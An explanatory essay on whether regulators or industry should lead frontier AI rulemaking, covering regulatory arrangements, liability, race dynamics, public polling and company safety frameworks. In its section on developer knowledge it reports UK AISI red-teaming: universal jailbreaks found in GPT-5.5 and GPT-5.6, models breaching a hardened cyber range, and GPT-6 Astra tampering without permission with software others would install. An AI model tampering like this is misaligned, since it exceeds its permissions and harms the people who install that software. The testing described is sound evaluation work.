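# Who should design the rules for frontier AI, regulators or industry, and how such rules could be put into effect

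## What it means to lead the design of AI rules

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions in biology. A few companies build these models. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and those in China include DeepSeek. The dispute over rules for these models is mainly about three dangers. A model might help someone make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, help attackers break into power grids and other critical infrastructure, or act on its own in ways that its developer can neither foresee nor stop. The effects of AI on jobs and copyright are debated separately.

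Governments can compel a company to act, but companies know far more about their own models. Most arguments about who should lead start from this mismatch. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice to policymakers partly on the assumptions that developers are in the best position to invent safety practices but have incentives that diverge from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information. Neither would be a good choice to make the rules alone, but rulemaking involves several jobs, and one body need not do them all.

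### Five tasks

*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2010), a study of private labour and environmental codes for multinational firms, divides regulation into rule-making, promotion and implementation, monitoring, adjudication and sanctions. A slightly different division is more useful for frontier AI, because the technology changes so quickly that updating rules is a separate task.

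Making rules for frontier AI involves five tasks. The first is to set the goal, which means deciding how much risk, and of what kind, the public should bear. One such goal is that no model should give a novice serious help in making a pathogen. The second is to write the detailed standard, which sets out which test to run, what score counts as dangerous and which safeguards are enough. The goal is like telling drivers to keep to a reasonable speed, and the standard is like posting a limit, to use an example from Schuett and colleagues. The third task is to check compliance by reading a company's reports, repeating its tests, inspecting its premises and hearing from its employees. The fourth is to punish breaches, which can mean publishing the company's name, fining it or shutting it out of the market. The fifth is to revise the rules when the models, or the understanding of them, change.

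A different body can do each task. In European product law, legislators set a broad requirement, and standards organisations appointed for the purpose write the technical specification. A firm that follows the specification is presumed to have obeyed the law. American stockbrokers answer to FINRA, a private body that writes and enforces rules for its members. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises FINRA.

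Schuett and colleagues offer four questions for deciding who should turn a broad requirement into a specific one: who has the expertise and information, how often the requirement will need updating and how hard that is, whose incentives fit the aim of the rule, and whether the body delegating the job can oversee the one doing it or take the job back. The answers may well conflict. A standards body full of industry staff may know the most about testing but also have the strongest interest in keeping compliance costs low. On speed, Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, favour agencies over legislatures because an agency can change a definition without a new statute. A private body that needs consensus among many parties can also be slow. Industry does not always have the most expertise. In nuclear power, US regulators began with more than the companies because the military had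 developed the technology first, though Schuett and colleagues are clear that AI is different.

The tasks also depend on one another. An auditor needs a standard to audit against, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards and generally require only that a company have some safety and security policy. Until someone writes a fuller standard, an outside auditor can do little more than check whether the company followed its own policy.

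### The range of arrangements

The seven arrangements below run roughly from least to most public control. "Industry body" means an association that the AI companies run.

| Arrangement | Who sets the goal | Who writes the detailed standard | Who checks compliance | Who punishes breaches | Who revises the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company, sometimes with a government | The company | The company | Nobody with legal power to enforce the promise; customers, investors and the press may react | The company, at will |
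| Self-regulation | Industry body | Industry body | Industry body, or each member for itself | Industry body, by censure or expulsion | Industry body |
| Co-regulation | Legislature | Industry and standards bodies, within duties set by law | Public agency, relying partly on company reports | Public agency and courts | Standards bodies for the detail, legislature for the duty |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (SRO) | Legislature | Industry body, with agency approval | Industry body | Industry body, with appeal to the agency and the courts | Industry body; the agency can reverse a change |
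| Licensed private auditors | Legislature | Public commission or expert group | Private auditors holding a government licence | Auditors, by refusing approval; government, by revoking an auditor's licence | Public commission or expert group |
| Direct regulation | Legislature | Public agency | Public agency | Public agency and courts | Public agency |
| Licensing | Legislature | Public agency | Public agency, before training or release | Public agency, by refusing or withdrawing permission | Public agency |

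The clearest recent case of a voluntary commitment is the accord on frontier AI that President Trump and six company heads signed on 29 September 2026. Commentators disagree about its merits but agree that it is voluntary. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls it a path toward a standard of self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) objects that company boards would run the audits and that no public authority would receive reports or impose sanctions.

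The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, could take on more of the tasks. It coordinates risk management among its members, which include every major US frontier developer except xAI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that it lacks statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Those three features distinguish a self-regulatory organization (SRO) from ordinary self-regulation, because they prevent companies from escaping the rules by leaving and let the supervising agency block rules it rejects. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published in July 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations predicted that the industry and the Trump administration would converge on such a body.

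Co-regulation is harder to spot because it can look like direct regulation. The EU's AI Act is a public law with public enforcement, but Thomas points out that it leaves technical standard-setting to private bodies made up mostly of industry participants. Proposals for licensed private auditors take at least two forms. Under "regulatory markets", a proposal Thomas examines, no company could deploy a model without a licensed auditor's approval. California's SB 813, a bill still pending when he wrote in April 2026, would let companies choose whether to use a licensed "independent verification organisation", and those that passed its review would gain some protection from lawsuits.

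The usual proposal for direct regulation is a new expert agency. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026), Ramzanali and Lenhart ask Congress to create one because they fear the government will otherwise keep stretching laws written for other industries to fit AI. Licensing goes further by requiring permission in advance. Markus Anderljung and others note in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that air travel, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all work this way, though they would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities.

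Actual laws often fit more than one row of the table. California and New York require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, but the companies still decide most of what those policies contain. Winter and Bullock observe that the resulting documents resemble the ones companies were already writing voluntarily. Every scheme with legal force must also specify which developers it covers, often through a compute threshold, which is based on the amount of computation used in training.

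Companies also differ on who should lead the design of the rules. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the main policy statements of five companies. Anthropic asks for a new agency with power to test models and block a release that poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm. Microsoft's 2023 blueprint would have a regulator license both models and the data centres that train them. Google proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their own models before a significant jump in capability. OpenAI wants the Commerce Department's existing testing centre, CAISI, to become the government's main tester, but does not say whether it should be able to halt a release. Meta rejects review before release and would instead give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training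 is under way. A company can therefore favour government-led design, and a government can favour leaving most of the work to companies, as in the September accord.

### Rules before release and liability after harm

Most of the table concerns what a company must do before anyone gets hurt. Whichever row applies, injured people can also sue for compensation under tort law. A regulator doesn't have to choose a test or a danger level for this liability to work. In principle, a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes will take care to avoid it, and will use its own knowledge to decide how.

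The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983) compares liability with regulation on four points: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay in full for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each method costs to run. The case for liability is stronger when companies know much more than regulators, and the case for regulation is stronger when companies could not pay for the harm or victims could not trace it to them.

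An example with invented figures shows how large the second effect can be. Suppose extra testing costs $100 million and lowers the chance of a $500 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The testing is worth 0.001 × $500 billion, or $500 million, to society, so the company should do it. But suppose the company could pay out at most $50 billion and victims would have an even chance of winning in court. The company's expected saving is then 0.001 × 0.5 × $50 billion, or $25 million, so liability alone gives it no reason to spend the $100 million. Thomas likewise argues that frontier developers discount a catastrophe beforehand because they would be unable to pay for it afterward. He adds that the harm may be irreversible by the time a court can assess what went wrong.

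Regulation is not automatically the better choice, because a regulator who misjudges the risk may order a useless $100 million test and overlook the useful one. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that either liability or regulation can be the better method, and that using both is generally better than relying on one.

Rules before release also differ in strength. Under direct regulation, a company must follow the rules or face penalties from the agency. Under licensing, it must get permission before releasing a model. The difference matters most when the agency is slow or short of staff, because if the agency does nothing, a company under direct regulation may release its model, while a company under licensing has to wait.

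### One test result under seven arrangements

Suppose a company tests how well its new model can guide someone through making a dangerous pathogen, and the model scores above the danger level. Somebody decided in advance where to set that level, and somebody must now decide whether to release the model.

Under a voluntary commitment, the company makes both decisions. In its safety framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the company's response to each, it may promise to add safeguards and to pause if they are not ready. Managers can rewrite that promise, and no official has the power to enforce it. Under self-regulation, the industry body sets the danger level and can censure or expel a member that ignores it, but the member can also leave and release the model anyway.

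Under co-regulation, a company has a legal duty to reduce the risk and a standard, which industry helped write, for how to do so. The company still makes the initial decision on whether to release a model, but it must justify that decision to an agency that can punish it. A company that has followed the recognised standard starts with a strong case.

Thomas works through a very similar case for a supervised SRO. Because of the score, the developer must submit further test results to the industry body before deployment. If the results are inadequate, it must add safeguards or withhold the model. A developer that skips the process faces suspension of the model and fines with the force of federal law. If the industry body failed to act, a supervising agency with powers like the SEC's could go to court itself.

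Under a system of licensed private auditors, the company submits its results to an outside firm. If the auditor's approval is compulsory, the auditor can block the release. In a voluntary scheme such as SB 813, the company can release the model without approval but gives up the protection from lawsuits that comes with it.

Under direct regulation, an agency's own rules would set the danger level and what must happen when a model reaches it. The company applies those rules and may release the model once it believes it has met them, but the agency can investigate, order a suspension or impose a fine. Under licensing, the company submits its results and must wait for the agency to decide whether the model can be released.

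If liability were the only arrangement, the company would decide alone, and a court might review the decision after someone had used the model to cause harm.

In every version, somebody has to know whether the test measures anything real, whether the score reflects the model's full ability and whether the proposed safeguards would work. Today the companies hold most of that knowledge. Somebody also has to be able to refuse a release when refusal costs the company money. According to Abbott and Snidal, effective regulation needs expertise, the capacity to operate, independence from the firms and some claim to represent the people affected. They find that firms' own schemes have the business expertise and managerial capacity but lack independence and represent narrow interests. Checking is awkward to assign because it requires an insider's understanding and an outsider's freedom to report bad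 news. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all wanted independent testing but disagreed about Washington's role in it. The question of who should lead is therefore better answered separately for each of the five tasks, by asking which need public authority and which need knowledge that, for now, only the companies have.

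## The arguments for industry-led and government-led design

Each side in the dispute relies on a handful of premises, and most of the disagreement is about whether they are true and how far they stretch. The case for letting industry lead goes roughly like this:

1. Developers know far more about their models than anyone in government does.
2. Laws go out of date faster than legislators and agencies can revise them.
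3. Governments cannot pay enough to hire the people who could close the gap.
4. Governments that do regulate mostly copy what the companies already do.
5. Therefore the companies should design the rules, and governments should enforce existing law and encourage good practice.

Few people defend all five steps in that form. The libertarian writer Adam Thierer comes closest with "permissionless innovation". As Winter and Bullock describe it, government would only enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards and similar tools. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, wants a firmer system. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, he expects industry bodies with enforceable rulebooks, audits and real sanctions to do much of the governing in the United States in the near term, because Congress is slow and factional and recent Supreme Court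 decisions have weakened federal agencies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, would build on companies' existing safety procedures by adding an independent standards board and outside auditors.

### What developers know that regulators don't

A developer knows more about its model than a regulator can find out, a gap economists call information asymmetry. For frontier AI, Thomas writes, this gap includes details of training data, training methods, safety evaluations and capability assessments. Some of this information is secret, and some is tacit, meaning that engineers know it but have not written it down, so a request for documents would not reveal it.

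Developers also have far more computing power for testing. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, in an automated search for universal jailbreaks in its model GPT-5.6. A universal jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to drop its safeguards across a wide range of dangerous requests.

But a company can know more than the regulator and still not know enough. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own adversarial testing of GPT-4 missed numerous capabilities that came to light after the release. A defender of the premise can answer that a public agency would have missed them too, and probably others. That was hard to dispute in 2023, when no government had much of a testing team, but it is easier now that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation inside the British government, has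 built up a track record.

Gadinis mentions one case in which AISI received OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its launch, found a universal jailbreak and published the result. So a government team with access to the model could find a serious flaw in a leading company's safeguards, the kind of discovery that is the developer's specialty according to the premise.

AISI published a more detailed result on 1 December 2026, from a cyber range called Zero Energy. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model can attack without hurting anyone, and this one imitates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it. SpecterOps, a private security firm, helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed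 the design. Unlike in earlier ranges, AISI did not plant a weakness for the model to find.

Each model started on a machine with network access but no login to the company's systems. It had to recover the stored, scrambled form of an administrator's password, which would give it control of the research part of the network. The results below combine the run counts in Constantin's report with the times and costs from Zorz (2026), *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

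| OpenAI model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The two newer models formed and tested hypotheses about the defences and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

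These numbers overstate the danger to a real company in some respects. OpenAI's safeguards were off, and no human defenders were watching the network. A misconfigured router also let the models pose as machines already inside the network, so they could skip the first stage of the break-in. But the models might have done better with a human attacker steering them or with a larger budget.

The test matters to this dispute because a public body designed it. It was hard enough to separate one generation of models from the next, and it gave an outside check on OpenAI's own rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cyber capability. AISI concluded that the evidence supported the rating. AISI has also reported findings that a company might prefer not to publicize. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, tampered without permission with software that other people would install,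 and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models.

Even so, AISI needed OpenAI's help, because it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with the cyber safeguards switched off, which only OpenAI could supply. AISI's forecasting was also no better than anyone else's. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to hold for much longer. And such a test shows what a model can do but very little about how the company trained it. The first premise therefore holds for how a model is made but is much weaker for measuring its dangerous abilities, as long as somebody can make the developer hand the model over.

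### Rules that go out of date

The pacing problem is the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, approvingly quotes Gavoor's claim that regulatory text "ages faster than the technology it purports to discipline".

AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that AI models can finish. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. If a legislature takes two years to pass a law, the tasks would become 8 times as long in that period at the eight-month rate, or about 34 times as long at the 4.7-month rate. Two models released after February beat both trends by a wide margin.

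Early rules have also regulated the wrong things. Winter and Bullock cite the 1992 US law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They think the government's hands-off approach to the early internet looks better in hindsight. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly argues that European Union officials write rules as if AI developed as predictably as industrial machinery.

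One objection is that the law's problem is poor maintenance more than slowness. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* looks at hiring. Federal guidelines of 1978 turned the general ban on job discrimination into technical specifications for paper-and-pencil tests. The ban still applies to hiring software, but neither Congress nor the responsible agency has written matching specifications for machine learning, so the companies that run the software are deciding those details themselves. On this account, the ban lasted for decades while the technical details went out of date, and an agency could have updated them at any time.

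*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the durability of general duties. It argues that legislators should hold back and let judges extend old principles to new problems case by case. Thomas replies that precedent builds up slowly and unpredictably, and that a regulator for frontier AI must be able to update its requirements without waiting for Congress or the courts.

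Thierer's side also argues that bad rules can lead to deaths. Winter and Bullock concede much of this. Strict regulation of nuclear energy, they write, arguably kept a clean source of power from becoming cheap, and air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people whom nuclear plants could have saved. But they use nuclear weapons to argue against Thierer. Nobody thinks private citizens should be free to buy those, and if AI acquires military uses on a comparable scale, some regulation will follow, whatever one thinks of regulators in general. The libertarian position therefore depends, they argue, on an unstated doubt that AI will become that powerful, and the cyber results make that doubt harder to hold.

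The pacing problem is a good reason to keep test scores and thresholds out of statutes. It is a weaker reason to let companies set them, because an agency or an independent standards body can also revise a technical document quickly. A company that can revise its own rules overnight can also weaken them, and companies have done so.

### Pay, and who copies whom

Thomas regards government pay scales, along with rigid hiring and management, as a barrier even where outside experts could get full access to a company's data. City Journal goes further, claiming that nobody in government can or should try to work out how to regulate AI. AISI is a counterexample to this stronger claim. Governments can also change their own pay rules, and Winter and Bullock argue that the stakes justify almost unlimited spending on expertise. But they point out that recruiting scarce specialists and setting up secure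 testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will start too late. The third premise is therefore partly self-fulfilling, because a government that accepts it will not hire the specialists whose presence would disprove it.

The fourth premise comes from Gadinis, who has written a book on how corporations govern themselves before laws are in place. He argues that the EU's AI Act copied the firms' arrangements for rulemaking, executive review and monitoring almost intact. Some of those arrangements are substantial. At Microsoft, a committee of senior executives writes the company's AI standard, and a separate office enforces it. The company's review of sensitive uses has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019, and it once led Microsoft to refuse to put real-time facial recognition on police body cameras.

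Even if Gadinis is right about the sequence, it doesn't follow that companies should have the last word, and he doesn't think they should. He points out that no independent party checks whether companies carried out the procedures, and that OpenAI's nonprofit board, designed as a check on the chief executive, failed when it tried to act as one. A government could reasonably copy a company's review procedure and still set a stricter limit on what reviewers can approve.

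Whether an industry's rules need enforcement also depends on whether a company can gain by breaking them. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, give the example of the American railroads, which agreed among themselves on time zones, track gauges and signalling. A railroad that chose its own gauge would mostly have harmed itself, so nobody had to enforce the agreement. Safety testing may be different, because a company that skips it can get to market first.

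According to Gavoor, companies regulate themselves partly to stave off federal or state intervention, so a credible threat of government action helps make industry rules work. Hadfield and Freedman worry that a voluntary scheme could lower the political demand for binding rules and leave only the appearance of accountability. Both can be true at different times, because the threat of intervention can lead companies to adopt a scheme that later weakens that threat.

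### The case for government

The opposing argument is mostly about incentives, and hardly at all about who knows most:

1. Much of the harm from a frontier model would fall on people who neither build it nor buy it.
2. Competition pushes companies to take less care than they would all prefer.
3. Some of the possible harms cannot be undone or compensated.
4. People who bear a risk have a claim to a say in how much of it to accept.
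5. Therefore a public authority should set rules that bind every developer.

The first premise describes what economists call an externality. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, they harm patients who had no contract with the developer and no chance to ask for a safer product. The developer will consider its own losses from lawsuits and bad publicity, but it has no commercial reason to consider all of the patients' losses.

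The usual reply is that benefits also reach outsiders. OpenAI argues that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing security holes than at exploiting them in real attacks, so giving defenders broad access makes everyone safer. If that is right, a regulator who delays a release also harms outsiders. This weakens the premise but doesn't refute it. A company's private calculation will probably still differ from the right answer for society, but the company may not always be too bold, and a regulator isn't justified in considering only the risks.

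### The race as a game between two companies

The second premise is less obvious than the first because it concerns companies that would prefer to be careful. An example with invented numbers shows how they could all still cut corners.

Companies A and B are about to release rival models. Each can test its model in full, or cut the testing short and release sooner. If both make the same choice, they split a $10 billion market evenly. If only one cuts its testing short, it takes $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion.

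Each rushed release adds two percentage points to the chance of a disaster. A disaster would cost each company $100 billion, whichever of them caused it, because customers would desert the whole industry. Each rushed release therefore lowers each company's expected profit by $2 billion (2% of $100 billion). The table gives expected profits in billions of dollars.

| | B tests in full | B rushes |
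|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 6 |
| **A rushes** | A 6, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

If A expects B to test in full, A earns $5 billion by testing in full and 8 − 2 = $6 billion by rushing. If A expects B to rush, A earns 2 − 2 = $0 by testing in full and 5 − 2 − 2 = $1 billion by rushing. Rushing is better by $1 billion in both cases. The same is true for B, so both rush and earn $1 billion each, although both would have earned $5 billion if they had tested in full. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or mistaken about the risk.

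The table leaves out everyone outside the two companies. If the disaster would also cost the public $1 trillion, each rushed release imposes an expected loss of $20 billion on people who had no part in the decision.

A public promise by both companies to test in full does not change these figures. A company still earns $6 billion if it breaks the promise while its rival keeps it, and nothing if it is the only one to keep it. The promise helps only if breaking it costs a company more than the $1 billion it gains by rushing, perhaps through lost customers or staff who resign. Thomas thinks this pressure is visible in practice, citing Anthropic's decision to give up a safety guarantee for new models, which it explained by saying that competitors were "blazing ahead", and OpenAI's cuts to the time it allows for testing before release.

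A binding rule lowers the expected profit from rushing. If the law requires full testing, and a company that rushes has a 50% chance of being caught and fined $4 billion, its expected fine is 0.5 × $4 billion, or $2 billion.

| | B tests in full | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests in full** | A 5, B 5 | A 0, B 4 |
| **A rushes** | A 4, B 0 | A −1, B −1 |

Testing in full is now better for A whatever B does. A earns 5 rather than 4 if B also tests in full, and 0 rather than −1 if B does not. Both companies therefore test, nobody pays a fine, and each earns 5 instead of 1. This explains how a company can sincerely ask for regulation while declining to act first. Hadfield and Freedman similarly write that a mandatory baseline protects a responsible developer from being undercut by a less careful competitor.

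The rule works only if the expected fine exceeds the gain from rushing. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the expected fine would be $0.8 billion, less than the $1 billion gain, and both companies would go back to rushing. The regulator therefore needs a way to verify that a company did the testing, so information asymmetry is a problem for the case for government-led design too.

Real competition could be milder than the example for several reasons. One is that speed may be worth less than the table assumes. If a company that rushed alone took $6.5 billion of the market instead of $8 billion, it would earn $4.5 billion after the expected loss and would do better to test. With these figures, rushing pays only if it takes more than $2 billion of sales from the other company.

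The companies also face this choice repeatedly, because they release new models every few months. Suppose each company tests in full until the other rushes, and then rushes in every later round. A company that rushes first gains $1 billion once, then loses $4 billion in every later round because it earns $1 billion instead of $5 billion. If it values each round at d times the one before, rushing leaves it worse off when 4d/(1 − d) is greater than 1, which is true whenever d is above 0.2. A company that places even a modest value on future earnings would therefore keep testing.

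That result depends on each company seeing what the other did and on many more rounds following. Neither condition is certain in AI. Outsiders can rarely tell how carefully a company tested, and a company that believes the first really powerful model will settle the contest may care little about later rounds. An enforceable contract could in principle overcome the companies' mutual suspicion, but antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Gavoor calls antitrust law the central legal limit on private governance, and Thomas wants Congress to create an exception.

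The hardest objection is that the rule doesn't reach every company. A company bound by American law and racing against an unbound foreign rival could end up in the top right corner of the first table, where it tests in full and earns nothing. Winter and Bullock doubt that restricting AI in liberal democracies would lower the long-run chance of catastrophe, because research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* describes a related danger, in which companies shop for a lenient country and governments loosen their rules to attract them. A government can respond by applying its rule to every company that sells to its citizens, wherever it is based, but this gives foreign developers a reason to comply only if they want American or European customers.

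### Harm that cannot be undone

The third premise is that some failures of frontier AI could not be reversed. Most safety rules began with accidents. Engineers studied what went wrong and changed the design, and fewer people died afterwards. Permissionless innovation makes good sense for technologies that can be corrected this way, because society can survive the mistakes and the law can catch up. But nobody could recall an engineered pathogen once it was spreading, and a developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot retrieve the copies other people have downloaded.

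For this reason, Beier and MacCarthy (2026) argue in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that regulation should first target risks that are large and hard to correct, in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control over AI systems. They consider the idea that industry alone could manage such risks somewhere between naive and hubristic.

Winter and Bullock accept the reasoning about catastrophe in theory, but deny that it shows what governments should do, because a powerful AI system might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war whose losses would be just as permanent. They also reject the strict precautionary principle, under which a developer must prove its product safe before going ahead, because regulation can do more harm than the risk it addresses.

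This is a fair criticism of an indefinite ban, but it has less force against a short check before release. A company can still release its model after waiting a month, but it cannot take back weights it has published. The wait is still a drawback, especially if the reviewer is slow. Beier and MacCarthy try to limit this by treating an audit as approved if the authority hasn't acted within a set time. Irreversibility therefore supports a time-limited check for certain dangerous capabilities before release, but it doesn't settle who should do the checking.

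### A claim to a say

The last premise would matter even if companies were cautious and well informed. Hadfield and Freedman distinguish governments' technical deficit from companies' democratic deficit. Governments lack the knowledge to turn a public demand for safe AI into workable requirements, while companies decide which risks to accept and whose interests count without being elected to do so. Engineers can estimate the chance that a model will help somebody build a weapon, but they have no special authority on whether society should accept that chance in return for faster medical research.

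The two kinds of question are hard to keep apart. Suppose a legislature bans models from giving a novice serious help in making a pathogen, and leaves experts to define "serious". A committee that sets the threshold at a 10 per cent improvement in the novice's success rate accepts a different level of public risk from one that sets it at 50 per cent, even if both call the choice technical. A public authority that sets only the broad goal may therefore delegate more of the decision about risk than it intends to. Beier and MacCarthy want users, creators and civil society to take part in writing the detailed rules.

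A sceptic can reply that government represents the people affected poorly, because many of them live in other countries and cannot vote in its elections, and because agencies can come to serve the companies they regulate. But those people have even less influence over a company's board. The objection is therefore a reason to open up the government's process, but it doesn't give companies a better claim to write the rules.

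### Whom the public trusts

Surveys bear on this last premise more than on any other. The most direct question comes from a poll that Navigator Research conducted from 1 to 5 October 2026. According to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), people could pick three entities that they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Entity | Share choosing it |
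|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Government gets much more support when pollsters ask a different question. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reports that 74% of voters in a Harris poll for Harvard wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The wording probably explains much of the gap. Navigator made people choose among rival bodies, while Harris described an agency that neither party would control. That description matters because Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that people want lawmakers to rein in AI but trust neither party to do it.

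In October, the University of Southern California surveyed 2,980 Americans from a nationally representative panel. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports that 76% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, including 86% of Democrats, 68% of Republicans and 73% of people who use AI every day. On the narrower subject of data centre development, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59% said the same of the national government.

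Americans want more regulation but have little confidence in either the government or the companies to provide it, and somewhat less in the companies. This supports the legitimacy argument for government-led design, since few people would trust an industry-run scheme at the start, but it doesn't show who would write better tests. The public's preference for independent experts also leaves open who would appoint them, pay them and give them the power to enforce rules.

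### Which of the five tasks each argument reaches

The case for industry-led design is strongest for writing and revising the detailed standard. Both tasks require current technical knowledge and are harder to do well when a legislature must approve every change. The same argument doesn't justify giving companies a special role in setting the goal, because knowing how a model works doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much danger other people should live with.

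Of the four tasks, the case for government is strongest on setting the goal and punishing breaches. Outsiders are exposed to harm and have a claim to a say in the goal. Because companies are in a race, a penalty has to reach every competitor, including those that would rather leave the club. The race argument requires that somebody can compel obedience to the rule, but the table would be the same if company engineers had drafted the rule. A person can therefore accept most of both arguments. A legislature would set the goal and the penalties, and people with recent experience of frontier models would draft the standard and keep it current, subject to a public veto over changes that lower the level of protection.

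The two arguments conflict over compliance checks, which require both inside knowledge and independence from the company. The Zero Energy test suggests that a public body can do a good part of this work if it has skilled staff and early access to the model with its safeguards off. AISI had both in November 2026. A regulator that depends on a company's goodwill for that access could lose it as soon as the findings became costly for the company.

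## What AI companies promised and what they did

At the White House in July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the eight promises listed in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). They agreed to test their systems before release, with some help from outside experts, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to guard unreleased model weights against theft, and to help outsiders report flaws. They also agreed to develop ways of marking AI-generated content, publish what their systems could and could not do, study the risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

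The July text covered only models more powerful than any then available. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that nobody set up a way to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. Outsiders could notice a missing watermark or report, but they had no way to notice careless handling of model weights unless an employee spoke up or someone stole the weights.

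Sixteen organisations made more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a risk was intolerable without safeguards. If no safeguard could keep a model's risk below the threshold, the organisation would not develop or release the model. But each organisation chose its own thresholds, ran its own tests and could keep commercially sensitive details private. It could also change its approach later if it publicly explained why.

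Mistral and Zhipu, a Chinese developer now known as Z.ai, clearly broke the Seoul commitments they had signed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), neither had published a framework by June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Neither has been penalized, because the commitments include no penalties.

### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A typical framework names a dangerous capability, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards that a model with that capability needs. The better ones also state who makes the decision and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

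Under Anthropic's rule on biological weapons, for example, if a model has enough knowledge of biology to help somebody make a dangerous weapon, the company must apply a set of protections called ASL-3. These include stronger defences against theft of the model's weights, as well as classifiers, which are programs that scan users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025.

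The tests are the weak point of these commitments. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, as a precaution. A company in more of a hurry could conclude from the same results that its model had not crossed the threshold, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

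Frameworks can also be vague about who makes the final decision. The experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. They could not tell which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without executives' agreement. They also found that companies rarely state thresholds as numbers, so a reader often can't tell what result would require stronger safeguards.

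### Scoring the White House promises

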